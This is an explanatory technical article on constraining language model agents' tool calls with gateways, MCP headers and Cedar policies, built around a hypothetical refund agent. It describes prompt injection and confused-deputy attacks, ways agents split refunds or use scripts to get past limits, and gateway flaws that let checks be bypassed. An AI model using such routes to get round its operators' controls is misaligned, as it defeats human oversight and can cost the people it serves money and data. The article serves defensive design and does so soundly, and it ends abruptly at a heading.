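# Gateways and policy as code for constraining the tool calls of language model agents

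## Tool calls and the places where they can be checked

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email, pay out money or run a command. The model itself only writes text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and give its arguments. Other software reads each request and can carry it out or refuse it. A gateway is a separate service that sits between agents and their tools and checks each call. Policy as code is the practice of keeping the rules for such checks as machine-readable text, which a team can version and test and a program can evaluate.

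At a hypothetical online shop, a customer-service agent can look up orders, issue refunds and run shell commands to prepare reports. The shop limits refunds to $500 each and $1,000 per session, and it forbids sending customer files outside the company. A customer asks for a $700 refund.

### One call, there and back

The ordinary program that runs the model is the harness. It sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of tools and a schema for the inputs of each. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract: the model emits a request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. For the refund, the model's output would look roughly like this:

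```json
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "toolu_01",
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "input": { "order": "A-1042", "account": "C-318", "amount": 700 }
    }
  ]
}
```

No money has moved yet. The harness reads the stop reason, extracts the name and the input, and runs the function of that name, which contacts the payment service. It puts the output into a result block with the call's identifier, adds the block to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then produces either another call or a final answer. The harness repeats this cycle, called the agent loop, as long as the responses stop for tool use.

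A refusal can travel back by the same route. The result block has an optional error field, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* provides for tools that fail, and a harness that declines to run the refund can fill it in:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Refused: refunds above $500 need a supervisor.",
  "is_error": true
}
```

The model reads this message like any other text and may act on it. According to Anthropic, when a request is invalid or lacks a parameter, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. After a $700 refund is refused, the model could therefore request two refunds of $350 instead.

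In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, bases his approach to safety on this division of labour. He argues that running a model does nothing by itself and that, since every side effect comes through a tool, a deterministic layer outside the agent should control side effects. That seems right, but the software that runs the tool may not belong to the developer. Anthropic runs web searches and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer's program usually learns of those calls only after they have finished, too late for a check in the developer's harness to stop them.

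### MCP, connectors and gateways

A developer can write every tool by hand as a function inside the harness, or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol by which agents list and call tools that separate servers offer. In MCP's official architecture, the host is the application around the model. It keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy. The host runs clients inside it, each of which connects to exactly one server. Servers receive only the context they need, so a server that pays refunds gets the amount and the account but not the complaint that led to the refund.

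The client first sends a `tools/list` request and gets back names, descriptions and input schemas, which the host passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client translates the choice into a second kind of request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-1042", "account": "C-318", "amount": 700 }
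  }
}
```

A real request must also carry the protocol version and some facts about the client, because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. Each request now stands alone, can go to any copy of the server, and repeats the tool's name in a header that gateways can read (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect one call with the next issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Because the shop's $1,000 limit applies to a session, the shop must now define the session and keep the count itself.

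A connector is a packaged link between an agent and one outside service, with its own credentials and list of actions. Many connectors are MCP servers. Docker's *The Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes such a server as an adapter around an existing system that turns the agent's request into commands the system already accepts. An API gateway, which is an older technology, sits in front of a company's programming interfaces, authenticates callers, limits how often they may call and forwards the traffic. An agent gateway does similar work for tool calls.

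MCP leaves the checking of tool calls to the people who write the software. The specification's chapter on tools, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. When Microsoft introduced its own toolkit in April 2026, it pointed out that the protocol has no built-in step that evaluates a policy before a call runs, so this step has to be added.

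### What a checkpoint has to satisfy

A checkpoint has an enforcement point, which holds the call and then passes or stops it, and a decision point, which works out the verdict from the rules and the facts. One program can do both jobs, but many designs split them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. Its instrumentation intercepts each action before it takes effect, and a separate monitor evaluates the policy. In the refund case, the decision can be a single comparison. Brooker gives a rule in Cedar, a language for access policies, that permits a refund when `context.input.amount < 500`. A request for 700 fails whatever the customer has written. A request for exactly 500 also fails, although the shop's own rule would allow it, and a test would reveal that discrepancy.

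The demands on such a component come from research on shared computers half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine, and it had to assume that some legitimate user might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Three requirements came with it:

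- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on the verdicts of a checker that an attacker can alter.
- It must always run. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The last two requirements are hard to meet together, as one of Anderson's examples shows. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the checker would answer that objection, but the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000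 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anyone who wants to call an agent's harness a reference monitor faces the same problem, because either some actions escape the check or the checker is too large to verify.

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that engineers still cite. Complete mediation requires a check of authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Least privilege gives every program and user only the rights the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a refund agent that doesn't need the open internet should not have access to it. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes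 easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Language model agents have trouble identifying the source of a request. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In a database, a programmer can separate commands from data so that the engine never runs the data as a command, but a language model has no such separation. It processes all its input as a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts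 the next one. In the shop's case, a sentence in an order note about a new refund procedure reaches the model through the same channel as the shop's own instructions.

An older incident shows why this is dangerous even when the system grants every right correctly. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found them sufficient and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else. Hardy argues that it held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way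 to specify which one it was acting on.

The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's credentials and reads the customer's text, so a refund prompted by an attacker reaches the payment service with the same credentials as a legitimate one. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output only where the user had authority to put it. David C doubts that anything comparable will cure language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". On that view, designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and should constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

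If the shop writes the $500 limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, the model will probably refuse most excessive refunds. But the instruction is only input to the model, and no component stops the payment when the model fails to follow it. Microsoft tested this kind of protection with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported policy violations in 26.67% of cases. This was a small in-house test used to introduce a product, and the figure reveals little about any other model. Even if a much better model kept to the limit 99 times in 100, an attacker who can open new conversations for free could keep trying until it failed.

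### Three test actions

The shop's rules give three actions on which to try any proposed check.

The first is the single refund of $700. Everything the check needs is in the call's arguments and the rule.

Next, the agent requests five $400 refunds to one account in the same session, each under $500. The running total is $800 after the second and would be $1,200 after the third, so a correct check stops the third. A stateless rule, which uses only the current call, passes all five, and the shop loses $2,000. A history-aware rule, which also uses earlier calls and their results, can catch them if the running total is stored somewhere.

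In the last case, the agent runs a shell script that uploads a customer file to an outside address. The tool call may contain only `sh weekly_report.sh`. The upload is a line inside the script and runs in a process that the shell starts, without another tool call to inspect.

### Where a check can sit

The closest place to check a tool call is in the agent's own software. Developers usually build agents with a software development kit (SDK), and many kits let them attach a hook, a function that runs before each tool call. A hook can read the conversation as well as the call. It can inspect a shell command, but not necessarily determine what a script run by that command will do. A gateway sits outside the agent's software and can check only the calls that go through it, but it can apply one set of rules to many agents, and the agents cannot rewrite it.

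The operating system can run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the program can reach. A sandbox cannot identify a refund, but it can block the script's upload by denying it a network connection. The tool itself can also enforce access control. For example, the payment service can refuse any refund above $500, whether the request comes from an agent or an employee. That check applies even if the agent bypasses the gateway, but it covers only that service.

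A person or a judge model, which is a second language model, can also decide whether a proposed call should run. Permission systems combine rights granted in advance with prompts that ask a user to approve a particular action. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model, a judge of this kind, immediately before tool execution. The person and the judge are only decision points, so neither can stop a refund unless a harness, gateway or other software holds the call until they decide.

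*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that researchers often use to test such checks. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal that arrives by prompt injection. The benchmark measures benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attack reaches its goal. Fixed code calculates both, without a language model as grader.

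The second benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has no attacker. It measures whether a customer-service agent for a retailer, an airline or a telecom company can resolve a request while following a written company policy. Another language model plays the customer. Scoring code checks the final state of the simulated records and, for the retail and airline tasks, whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes.

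## The case for a gateway between the agent and its tools

In the January 2026 post that contains the refund rule quoted earlier, Brooker proposes putting the agent in a box, his name for the deterministic layer outside it. He grants that alignment work, careful prompting and good context management help an agent finish its tasks, but he thinks they cannot make it safe. People build agents for their ability to find routes that nobody planned, which makes it hard to guarantee what the model will attempt. A rule outside the agent works without that guarantee. If the box permits one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the shop can calculate the most it could lose without knowing about the latest prompt injection.

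The cloud version of the box has two parts, a runtime and a gateway. The runtime gives each agent session an isolated place to run its loop, execute generated code and store data, and it blocks every network packet not bound for the gateway. Brooker calls the gateway the "singular hole in the box". It determines which tools the agent can reach, and a policy at the gateway limits what the agent can do with them.

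This design deals easily with two of the three test actions. The gateway compares $700 with the limit and refuses the refund. The customer file stays inside too, although the gateway plays no part in that: the runtime gives the script's packets nowhere to go. (If the shell runs on an employee's laptop, outside such a runtime, the upload avoids the gateway altogether.)

The five $400 refunds are harder to stop. Brooker's printed policy is stateless, so it would allow all five. His other policy, one refund per order, would stop them only if they all concerned the same order. It also needs a record of earlier refunds, which a Cedar rule cannot keep. According to its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that Brooker describes now offers a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier actions in a session and keep a running total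 under a budget.

In a footnote, Brooker adds the condition that nobody should be able to turn the tools themselves into deputies with unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud providers have already done much of this work, because they design their services with badly intentioned clients in mind. That is plausible for a large payment company but less so for an internal tool that a shop's staff wrote for one another, where a call that satisfies every rule at the gateway might still do harm.

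### Why one checkpoint

The shop could write the $500 limit into the refund function and do without a gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says such checks are more robust than instructions in a prompt, but become difficult to audit and manage once a company has many tools and services. A security team has to read application code to check that the right limits exist, and changing a limit requires finding every function that contains it. A gateway keeps the rules in one place outside both the agent and the tools, so the team can verify them separately from the application.

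Once a team attaches a policy to AWS's gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, including calls to new tools that nobody announced. A rule can also combine facts of different reliability. In AWS's example of a rule for bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed claim in the caller's credentials, which the model cannot alter. The order quantity comes from the model's arguments, which may be wrong or malicious, so the rule accepts only quantities of 50 or more.

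AWS, which sells this gateway, says little about the drawbacks of a central checkpoint. Checks built into each tool are stronger because they apply whatever route a call takes. A central gateway is easier to maintain, since a security team is more likely to get a rule right if it can find, read and change it quickly. An organization can use both.

A gateway for tools also gives only a limited view of the agent, because it captures the actions the model proposes but not the conversation. Ric Smith of Okta, an identity company that launched its own agent gateway in September 2026, says full visibility requires capturing both, the conversation from a position in front of the model and the proposed actions from one behind it (interview reported in Anthony (2026), *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*).

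### One refund on its way through

Suppose the agent requests a permitted refund of $300. Products differ in the order and number of their checks, but the request passes through roughly these stages.

The tool call arrives with an access token, a signed string from the service that logs users in, which identifies the caller. The gateway verifies the signature and then the audience, a field that names the service for which the token is valid. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* explains that operators of AWS's gateway list the client programs and audiences they accept. The security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require every server to check that a token was meant for it and forbid servers to pass the token to other services. Otherwise, a malicious weather server could use the token it received to pay refunds.

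By this point the agent has already asked for the list of tools, and the gateway may have shortened it. In December 2025 the software company Red Hat described a gateway that puts several MCP servers behind one address. In its example, a developer may use four tools across a code-review server, GitHub and a weather service. One component reads her permissions from her token and writes them into a signed header. Another verifies the signature and returns only those four tools. AWS's gateway similarly leaves out any tool that its Cedar rules would refuse in every case.

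Giving the model a short list of tools prevents some bad choices, but it isn't enough protection by itself, because text on a web page can name a tool that isn't on the list. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *AI Agent Gateway*, Tuskira's open-source gateway therefore checks again when the agent calls a tool, and refuses any tool outside the agent's profile.

The gateway then checks the tool's name and arguments, and the call passes both checks because the agent may use `issue_refund` and 300 is below 500. Next it applies rate limits, which are a crude defence against the five $400 refunds. With a ceiling of $500 per refund and two refunds per session, nobody can take more than $1,000 in a session, but the limit would also refuse a third refund of $20.

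Counting has also become harder. Since July 2026, an MCP server that needs a person's confirmation answers the call with a request for input, and the client then resends the original call with the answer attached. *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026) gives the example of a billing tool that needs confirmation of a refund. A gateway that counts calls instead of payments would count that refund twice.

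The gateway then attaches the credential that the payment service accepts, which is called credential injection. Red Hat's gateway does this in two ways. For the code-review server, it sends Alice's token to the login service and gets back a narrower one, valid only for that server. GitHub's server requires a personal access token instead, so the gateway fetches Alice's from a vault, a separate store for secrets with an entry for each user and server. Alice never sees that token, and no server receives her original one. Because the keys are never in the model's context, prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. An attacker can still exploit the confused deputy problem by getting the agent to use a key in any call that the rules permit.

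The gateway can also inspect the tool's response. MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Agent Policies*, a catalogue of ready-made checks, includes one that looks for personal data in both requests and responses. Checking responses is important because they normally go into the model's context, even when they contain a customer's address or an instruction that an attacker planted.

Finally, the gateway logs the call and the verdict, even when it refuses the call and the payment service never receives it. These logs can also be a liability. Tuskira's gateway, for example, can carry traffic to models as well as tools, and its demonstration version stores up to 1 MiB of each prompt and each response unless the operator turns storage off.

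Managed connectors can also go through a gateway, even when a provider runs the calls on its own servers, out of reach of the developer's harness. In February 2026 AWS introduced a way to put a gateway in front of such calls. The developer names the gateway as a tool connector in a request to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. Within that request, Bedrock fetches the tools from the gateway, presents them to the model and runs the calls on AWS's side. The customer's existing gateway configuration and access permissions still apply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026). Because the developer no longer has a loop in which to put a hook, the customer's own rules can go only in the gateway or the tool itself.

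### The MCP revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, every MCP message sent over HTTP went to the same address, with the tool's name inside a JSON body. To treat a refund differently from a request for the tool list, a gateway had to decrypt the traffic, hold the body and parse it. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a rule that security teams wanted but usually did not get. The rule allows each tenant (a customer organisation on a shared system) ten `execute_sql` calls a minute and bars the staging fleet, the machines used to test software before release, from using the tool in the region `eu-central-1`.

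Besides removing sessions, the revision copied the facts that such a rule needs into headers, the labelled lines ahead of the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires `Mcp-Method` on every request and `Mcp-Name` on every tool call. A server can also mark a parameter in a tool's schema, and clients must then copy that argument into a header that begins with `Mcp-Param-`. The specification's example is a database tool that marks its region but not its query. A call to it could look like this:

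```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Name: execute_sql
Mcp-Param-Region: eu-central-1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": { "region": "eu-central-1",
                   "query": "SELECT total FROM orders" },
    "_meta": { ... } } }
```

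The gateway can now apply the rule without reading the request body. It identifies the caller as part of the staging fleet from the token, reads the tool and region from two headers, and rejects the call. For the rate limit, it keeps a counter per tenant and tool. It should take the tenant from the token too, because header values come from the tool call's arguments, and an agent under an attacker's influence could name a different tenant on each call. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers forbids servers and gateways from treating such values as trusted input for security decisions.

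A dishonest client could put a permitted region in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Any server that reads the body must therefore compare the two and, if they differ, reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. A gateway can safely refuse a call based on its headers, since a false header would have led to a rejection anyway. Allowing a call based on its headers is safe only if another server compares them with the body correctly. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, published by Tigera, which makes such a gateway, recommends refusing calls early based on headers but reading the full body before allowing anything sensitive.

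For the $700 refund, a gateway can read the amount from a header only if the payment server marks `amount` and the schema declares it as an integer, because the revision bars the general `number` type from headers. If the server does not mark it, the amount stays in the body, and the gateway can tell from the headers only that the call requests a refund.

Older clients can bypass rules enforced on headers unless the operator plans for them. The November 2025 version does not require servers to compare headers with bodies, so a client that declares that version can put any region in the header, or none. The specification advises gateways that enforce rules on headers to reject requests with an older version or no version. Körbächer also allows sending those requests down a path that parses bodies. The operator has to choose between these options deliberately. Classmethod's *I Tried Enabling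 MCP 2026-07-28 on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (2026) reports that calls in the old version still succeeded after the new version was added to a minimal test gateway.

The version check must also cover every route. Körbächer's illustrative configuration applies it to the route for European regions but not to the catch-all route below, so an old-style call with no region header would go through to the default server. The gateway must decode header values before comparing them. Values with non-ASCII characters are encoded in headers, so a rule about a region named São Paulo would fail to match, without raising an error, if the gateway compared the raw text.

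### When the gateway and the tool read different requests

The main objection to gateways is that the tool may act on something other than what the gateway checked, for example when the header and body don't match. The gateway may then apply a good rule to the wrong request. In *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, Guan (2026) looked for such gaps in agentgateway, an open-source gateway for MCP and other traffic, and set out three contracts that a gateway has to keep.

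The translation contract concerns gateways that turn an MCP call into an ordinary web request for an existing service. The gateway moves each argument from the JSON into the path, the query string or a header of the new request, and the argument must stay in the field that the service's schema assigns to it. Earlier research by a developer known as spacewander found that four gateways (Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla) let arguments alter other parts of the request, although they used different programming languages and HTTP software. At the shop, an order number might make the payment service perform a different operation from the harmless one the gateway approved. Since version 0.12.0, agentgateway has encoded the values it puts into paths and queries, accepted only the headers that the schema declares, and stopped arguments from replacing protected headers.

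Under the inspection contract, a rule must be able to detect whether it has the complete request. Gateways limit how much of a request body they hold in memory, because a large enough body could exhaust it. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave its rules only the first part of an oversized body, without indicating that the rest was missing, and forwarded the whole body to the tool. A rule searching for a forbidden value could therefore miss it if it appeared later in the body. Version 1.4.0 gives a rule the body only if all of it fits within the limit, and provides the first part under a separate name for rules that need only that part.

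The session contract applies to older versions of MCP, in which a client resumes a session by its identifier. The gateway must check that the session belongs to the server whose policy it is about to apply. Agentgateway did not check this before version 1.4.0, so it could apply one route's lenient policy to a call while sending it over an existing connection to a server with a strict policy. The project's advisory rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Agentgateway now stores the server's identity with each session and rejects a mismatch. The July revision of MCP removes sessions and therefore this problem, but the other two problems remain wherever a gateway translates requests or inspects bodies.

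Agentgateway's developers repaired all three faults. The faults don't refute the idea of a gateway, but they do qualify Brooker's assurance that no errant prompt can get past a policy at the edge of the box. In the first two cases, the check was defeated by the tool's arguments, which the model writes and an injected instruction can influence. The assurance holds only if the gateway reads exactly what the tool will receive. Anderson's third requirement, a checker small enough to verify, is also hard to meet for a program that authenticates callers, stores credentials, translates protocols, routes traffic and supports several versions at once. Guan notes that every new backend and protocol version adds paths through those controls.

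### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a check produces no verdict, for example because the decision point has crashed or a rule refers to a field that the request lacks. The gateway can then block the call (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed. In practice, the wording of a rule can determine which happens without anyone noticing.

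Agentgateway's repair of the inspection fault has this side effect. If a body is too large, the gateway cannot evaluate a rule that refers to it. Consider two ways to write the shop's limit, in simplified form:

```
deny     if amount > 500
require  amount <= 500
```

The deny rule and the require rule give the same result when the gateway can read the amount, but not when it can't. A deny rule stops a call only if its condition is true, so if evaluating the condition produces an error, the call reaches the payment service unless another rule stops it. A require rule lets a call continue only if its condition is true, so the same error stops the call. An allow rule that fails to evaluate also grants nothing, and the call stays blocked unless another rule allows it. Guan reports that agentgateway's documentation therefore recommends allow or require rules wherever a failure to evaluate must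 block the call.

Körbächer's regional rule has the riskier form. If the team instead listed the regions that the staging fleet may use, the rule would also stop calls with a missing or unreadable region.

A gateway can let forbidden calls through even when its rules are good. AWS's gateway lets customers attach their own functions, called interceptors, which examine a request and return a verdict in a fixed format. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026), a vendor's guide to connecting a policy engine through an interceptor, warns that if a denial also includes the request to forward, the gateway may ignore the denial and execute the call. AWS also provides a mode that only logs verdicts, so that a team can try its rules on live traffic before enforcing them. If nobody turns on enforcement afterwards, every forbidden refund goes through,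 even though the log records it as denied. After testing a $700 refund, the shop should therefore also send malformed requests and switch off the decision point.

Failing closed means that no agent in the shop can pay a refund while the decision point is down. Most shops would accept that for payments, but fewer would accept it for a tool that looks up opening hours.

### Credentials and failure in one place

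One objection to a gateway is that it concentrates credentials and failure, so that a single outage stops every agent at once. Documented cases from 2026 give this objection some support. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies put between their applications and model providers, suffered two attacks within five weeks.

Underhill (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* that in March attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM's package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which stole credentials, tokens and infrastructure data from development and production systems. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. Trend Micro connected the attack to a larger campaign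 against developers' tools by a group called TeamPCP. The campaign did not single out AI infrastructure, but a proxy that holds many API keys and cloud credentials is a valuable target.

The second attack used a flaw in LiteLLM's own code. An attacker without a valid key could inject commands into the database query that the gateway ran to check keys. Attempts began about 36 hours after disclosure. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted the tables that held keys and provider credentials. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes an expert who points out that the gateway also holds the routing logic, the prompts and the responses.

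Neither case exactly matches a tool gateway. The reports concern LiteLLM as a gateway to models more than to tools, and the March packages endangered anyone who installed them, whether or not they ran a gateway. But a tool gateway holds the same kind of secrets, and at the shop those include credentials that can be used to pay out money.

Defenders of gateways reply that the alternative is worse. Pogorelec writes that without a gateway, a team usually has model keys and MCP credentials in each agent's configuration, on every laptop and build machine, where anyone who obtains a configuration file also gets its credentials. A single store is easier to guard, and the team can replace a stolen key there without hunting for copies. Some designs also limit what a leak reveals. In Red Hat's design, the long-lived secrets stay in the vault, and each exchanged token works for only one server. An intruder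 who took over the gateway could probably still request the secrets one by one, because the gateway has its own credential for the vault.

How much access a leaked key gives depends largely on the gateway's settings. In Tuskira's gateway, a caller whose key has no profile attached can choose any profile by name, so anyone who obtains such a key can use every tool that any profile allows. A key bound to a narrow profile gives access only to the tools in that profile, and Tuskira's sample profile for build machines allows just one tool.

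Because the July revision leaves no protocol sessions to track, the shop can run several copies of the gateway behind a load balancer and keep working if one machine crashes. Every copy would still share a flaw like LiteLLM's.

The reply is convincing for a company with dozens of agents and keys scattered among them, but weaker for a shop with one refund agent and one payment key. The gateway gives the shop one more program to patch within a day or so of a vulnerability being disclosed, and a $500 limit inside the payment service would stop the $700 refund without a gateway.

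## The case for rules written as code

Wherever the shop enforces its $500 limit, someone has to write it in a form software can apply. AWS argues against writing it in English or in a general-purpose language such as Python. English is ambiguous, and applying it to each call would require another language model. Python is exact, but a Python function can run forever or change data while it decides, and no general method can determine from its code everything it would permit.

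*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily access rules go wrong when they are written in ordinary code. In its example, a to-do-list application protects each list with four nested conditions, and a programmer who drops a single `not` can open the list to strangers. The paper proposes moving such conditions into a small language made only for access rules, so that the application makes one fixed call to an engine that evaluates them.

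Cedar's policy language has to be small because expressive power conflicts with its designers' other aims of speed, safety and analysis. It has no general loops and no operations that change data, so every evaluation ends, and the same request, rules and data always produce the same verdict. These restrictions also let a program compare sets of rules mathematically, over every possible request instead of a sample of test cases.

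### A refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. It then identifies a principal (who is asking), an action (the operation) and a resource (the thing acted on), and conditions may follow. A version for the shop, adapted from the example in AWS's *Policy Overview*, looks like this, with a short name in place of the gateway's full Amazon identifier:

```
permit(
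  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

When the agent requests a $300 refund, the gateway takes the principal and its tags from the signed access token. It takes the action and everything in `context.input` from the model's tool call. The model can therefore request any amount, but it cannot give itself the `refund-agent` role.

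A rule can also check the call against the token. If the login service put the logged-in customer's account number into the token, the shop could require `principal.getTag("account") == context.input.account`, and an injected instruction to refund somebody else's account would fail. This partly solves Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the request now includes evidence of whom the agent is acting for.

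Cedar combines the results of all the rules in one fixed way:

```
allow the call  ⇔  (at least one permit is true) and (no forbid is true)
```

The $300 refund meets the permit rule's conditions because the role is correct and the amount is within the $500 limit. No forbid rule applies, so the call goes on to the payment service.

Under this formula, Cedar denies a call by default unless a permit matches it, and any matching forbid overrides every permit. For emergencies, AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends the single line `forbid(principal, action, resource);`. A team that discovers an attack can add it to stop all tool calls through the gateway without finding and removing the permits. Conijn (2026), in *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, uses the same property to guard against later changes. In Conijn's example, one rule permits a tool for expenses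 below $50 and another forbids it for expenses of $50 or more. Cedar would refuse the larger expenses even without the forbid, but the forbid ensures that it still refuses them if a colleague later adds a looser permit.

However, Cedar's forbid rules share a weakness with agentgateway's deny rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. A rule forbidding amounts above 500 therefore has no effect when the amount is missing. Cedar's main safeguard is checking rules for such errors before anyone uses them.

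### The test actions

The $700 refund doesn't meet the permit's condition, and no other permit allows it, so the call fails. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the agent receives an error stating that no policy applies to the request and that it was denied by default. The message is accurate but omits the $500 limit, so the model has to guess what would succeed.

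*Beyond Denial* (2026) proposes, in an experiment with the agent OpenClaw, letting the agent ask what the policy allows before it makes a call. Cedar can use partial evaluation to evaluate a rule with some inputs fixed and others unknown. With the principal and action fixed, the shop's rule reduces to `context.input.amount <= 500`, and the agent can plan within that limit. An agent under an attacker's influence could use the same answer to request exactly $500 each time, but a good limit should not depend on secrecy.

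All five $400 refunds go through because the rule is stateless and Cedar always gives identical requests the same verdict. Cedar could enforce the session limit if another program tracked the total. A shop with its own gateway could store the total in a database and send it with each request, and a rule requiring `context.refunded + context.input.amount <= 1000` would then block the third refund. AWS's gateway does not allow this in plain Cedar, because AWS's *Schema constraints* limits such rules to the call's arguments, and the *Policy authoring guide* adds only the time of day and date. On that gateway, rules about earlier calls need Dogwood, the extended language mentioned above.

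The script that uploads a customer file poses a different problem. If the shop puts its shell tool behind the gateway and writes no permit for it, Cedar refuses every command, including harmless ones. If the shop permits the tool, the rule can examine the text `sh weekly_report.sh`, but that text does not contain the upload. AWS's *Limitations* notes that Cedar can match text with wildcards but has no regular expressions, a richer notation for patterns. Regular expressions would not help here either. Even a rule that permits only this exact command would allow it after somebody had changed the script.

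### From the tool list to a schema

Cedar's validator checks every rule before use against a schema, which lists the actions that exist and the data each one carries. AWS's gateway generates this schema from MCP servers' descriptions of their tools. Each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become typed fields of `context.input`.

Checking rules against a schema catches misspelt names. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* requires three underscores between the server's name and the tool's name, but AWS's overview prints two in its refund rule. Without the schema, a forbid rule with the wrong name would silently fail because it would never match a call. With it, the gateway rejects the rule because the action does not exist.

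If the payment server marks `amount` as optional, the validator also rejects any rule that reads it without first testing `context.input has amount`. Cutler and colleagues proved that rules that pass validation cannot fail because of a type mismatch or a missing attribute. They can still fail for other reasons, such as reading data about an entity that the application never supplied.

Types can cause surprises too. A JSON `integer` becomes a whole number in Cedar, and `amount <= 500` works. A JSON `number`, which a tool needs if it accepts $19.99, becomes a decimal, and the comparison takes another form:

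```
context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.00"))
```

The gateway also uses partial evaluation to hide tools that its rules would always refuse. At that point it has the caller's identity but not the arguments of any future call. If the caller lacks the refund role, the shop's permit is false for any amount, so the gateway hides the refund tool. The gateway shows the tool to the refund agent because the permit still depends on the amount, although a later call for $700 will fail.

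These rules apply only to tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, such as files and records, for agents to read, and AWS's gateway always lets requests for resources through. If the shop published a customer file as a resource, the gateway's Cedar rules would not stop the agent from reading it.

### What Cedar Analysis finds

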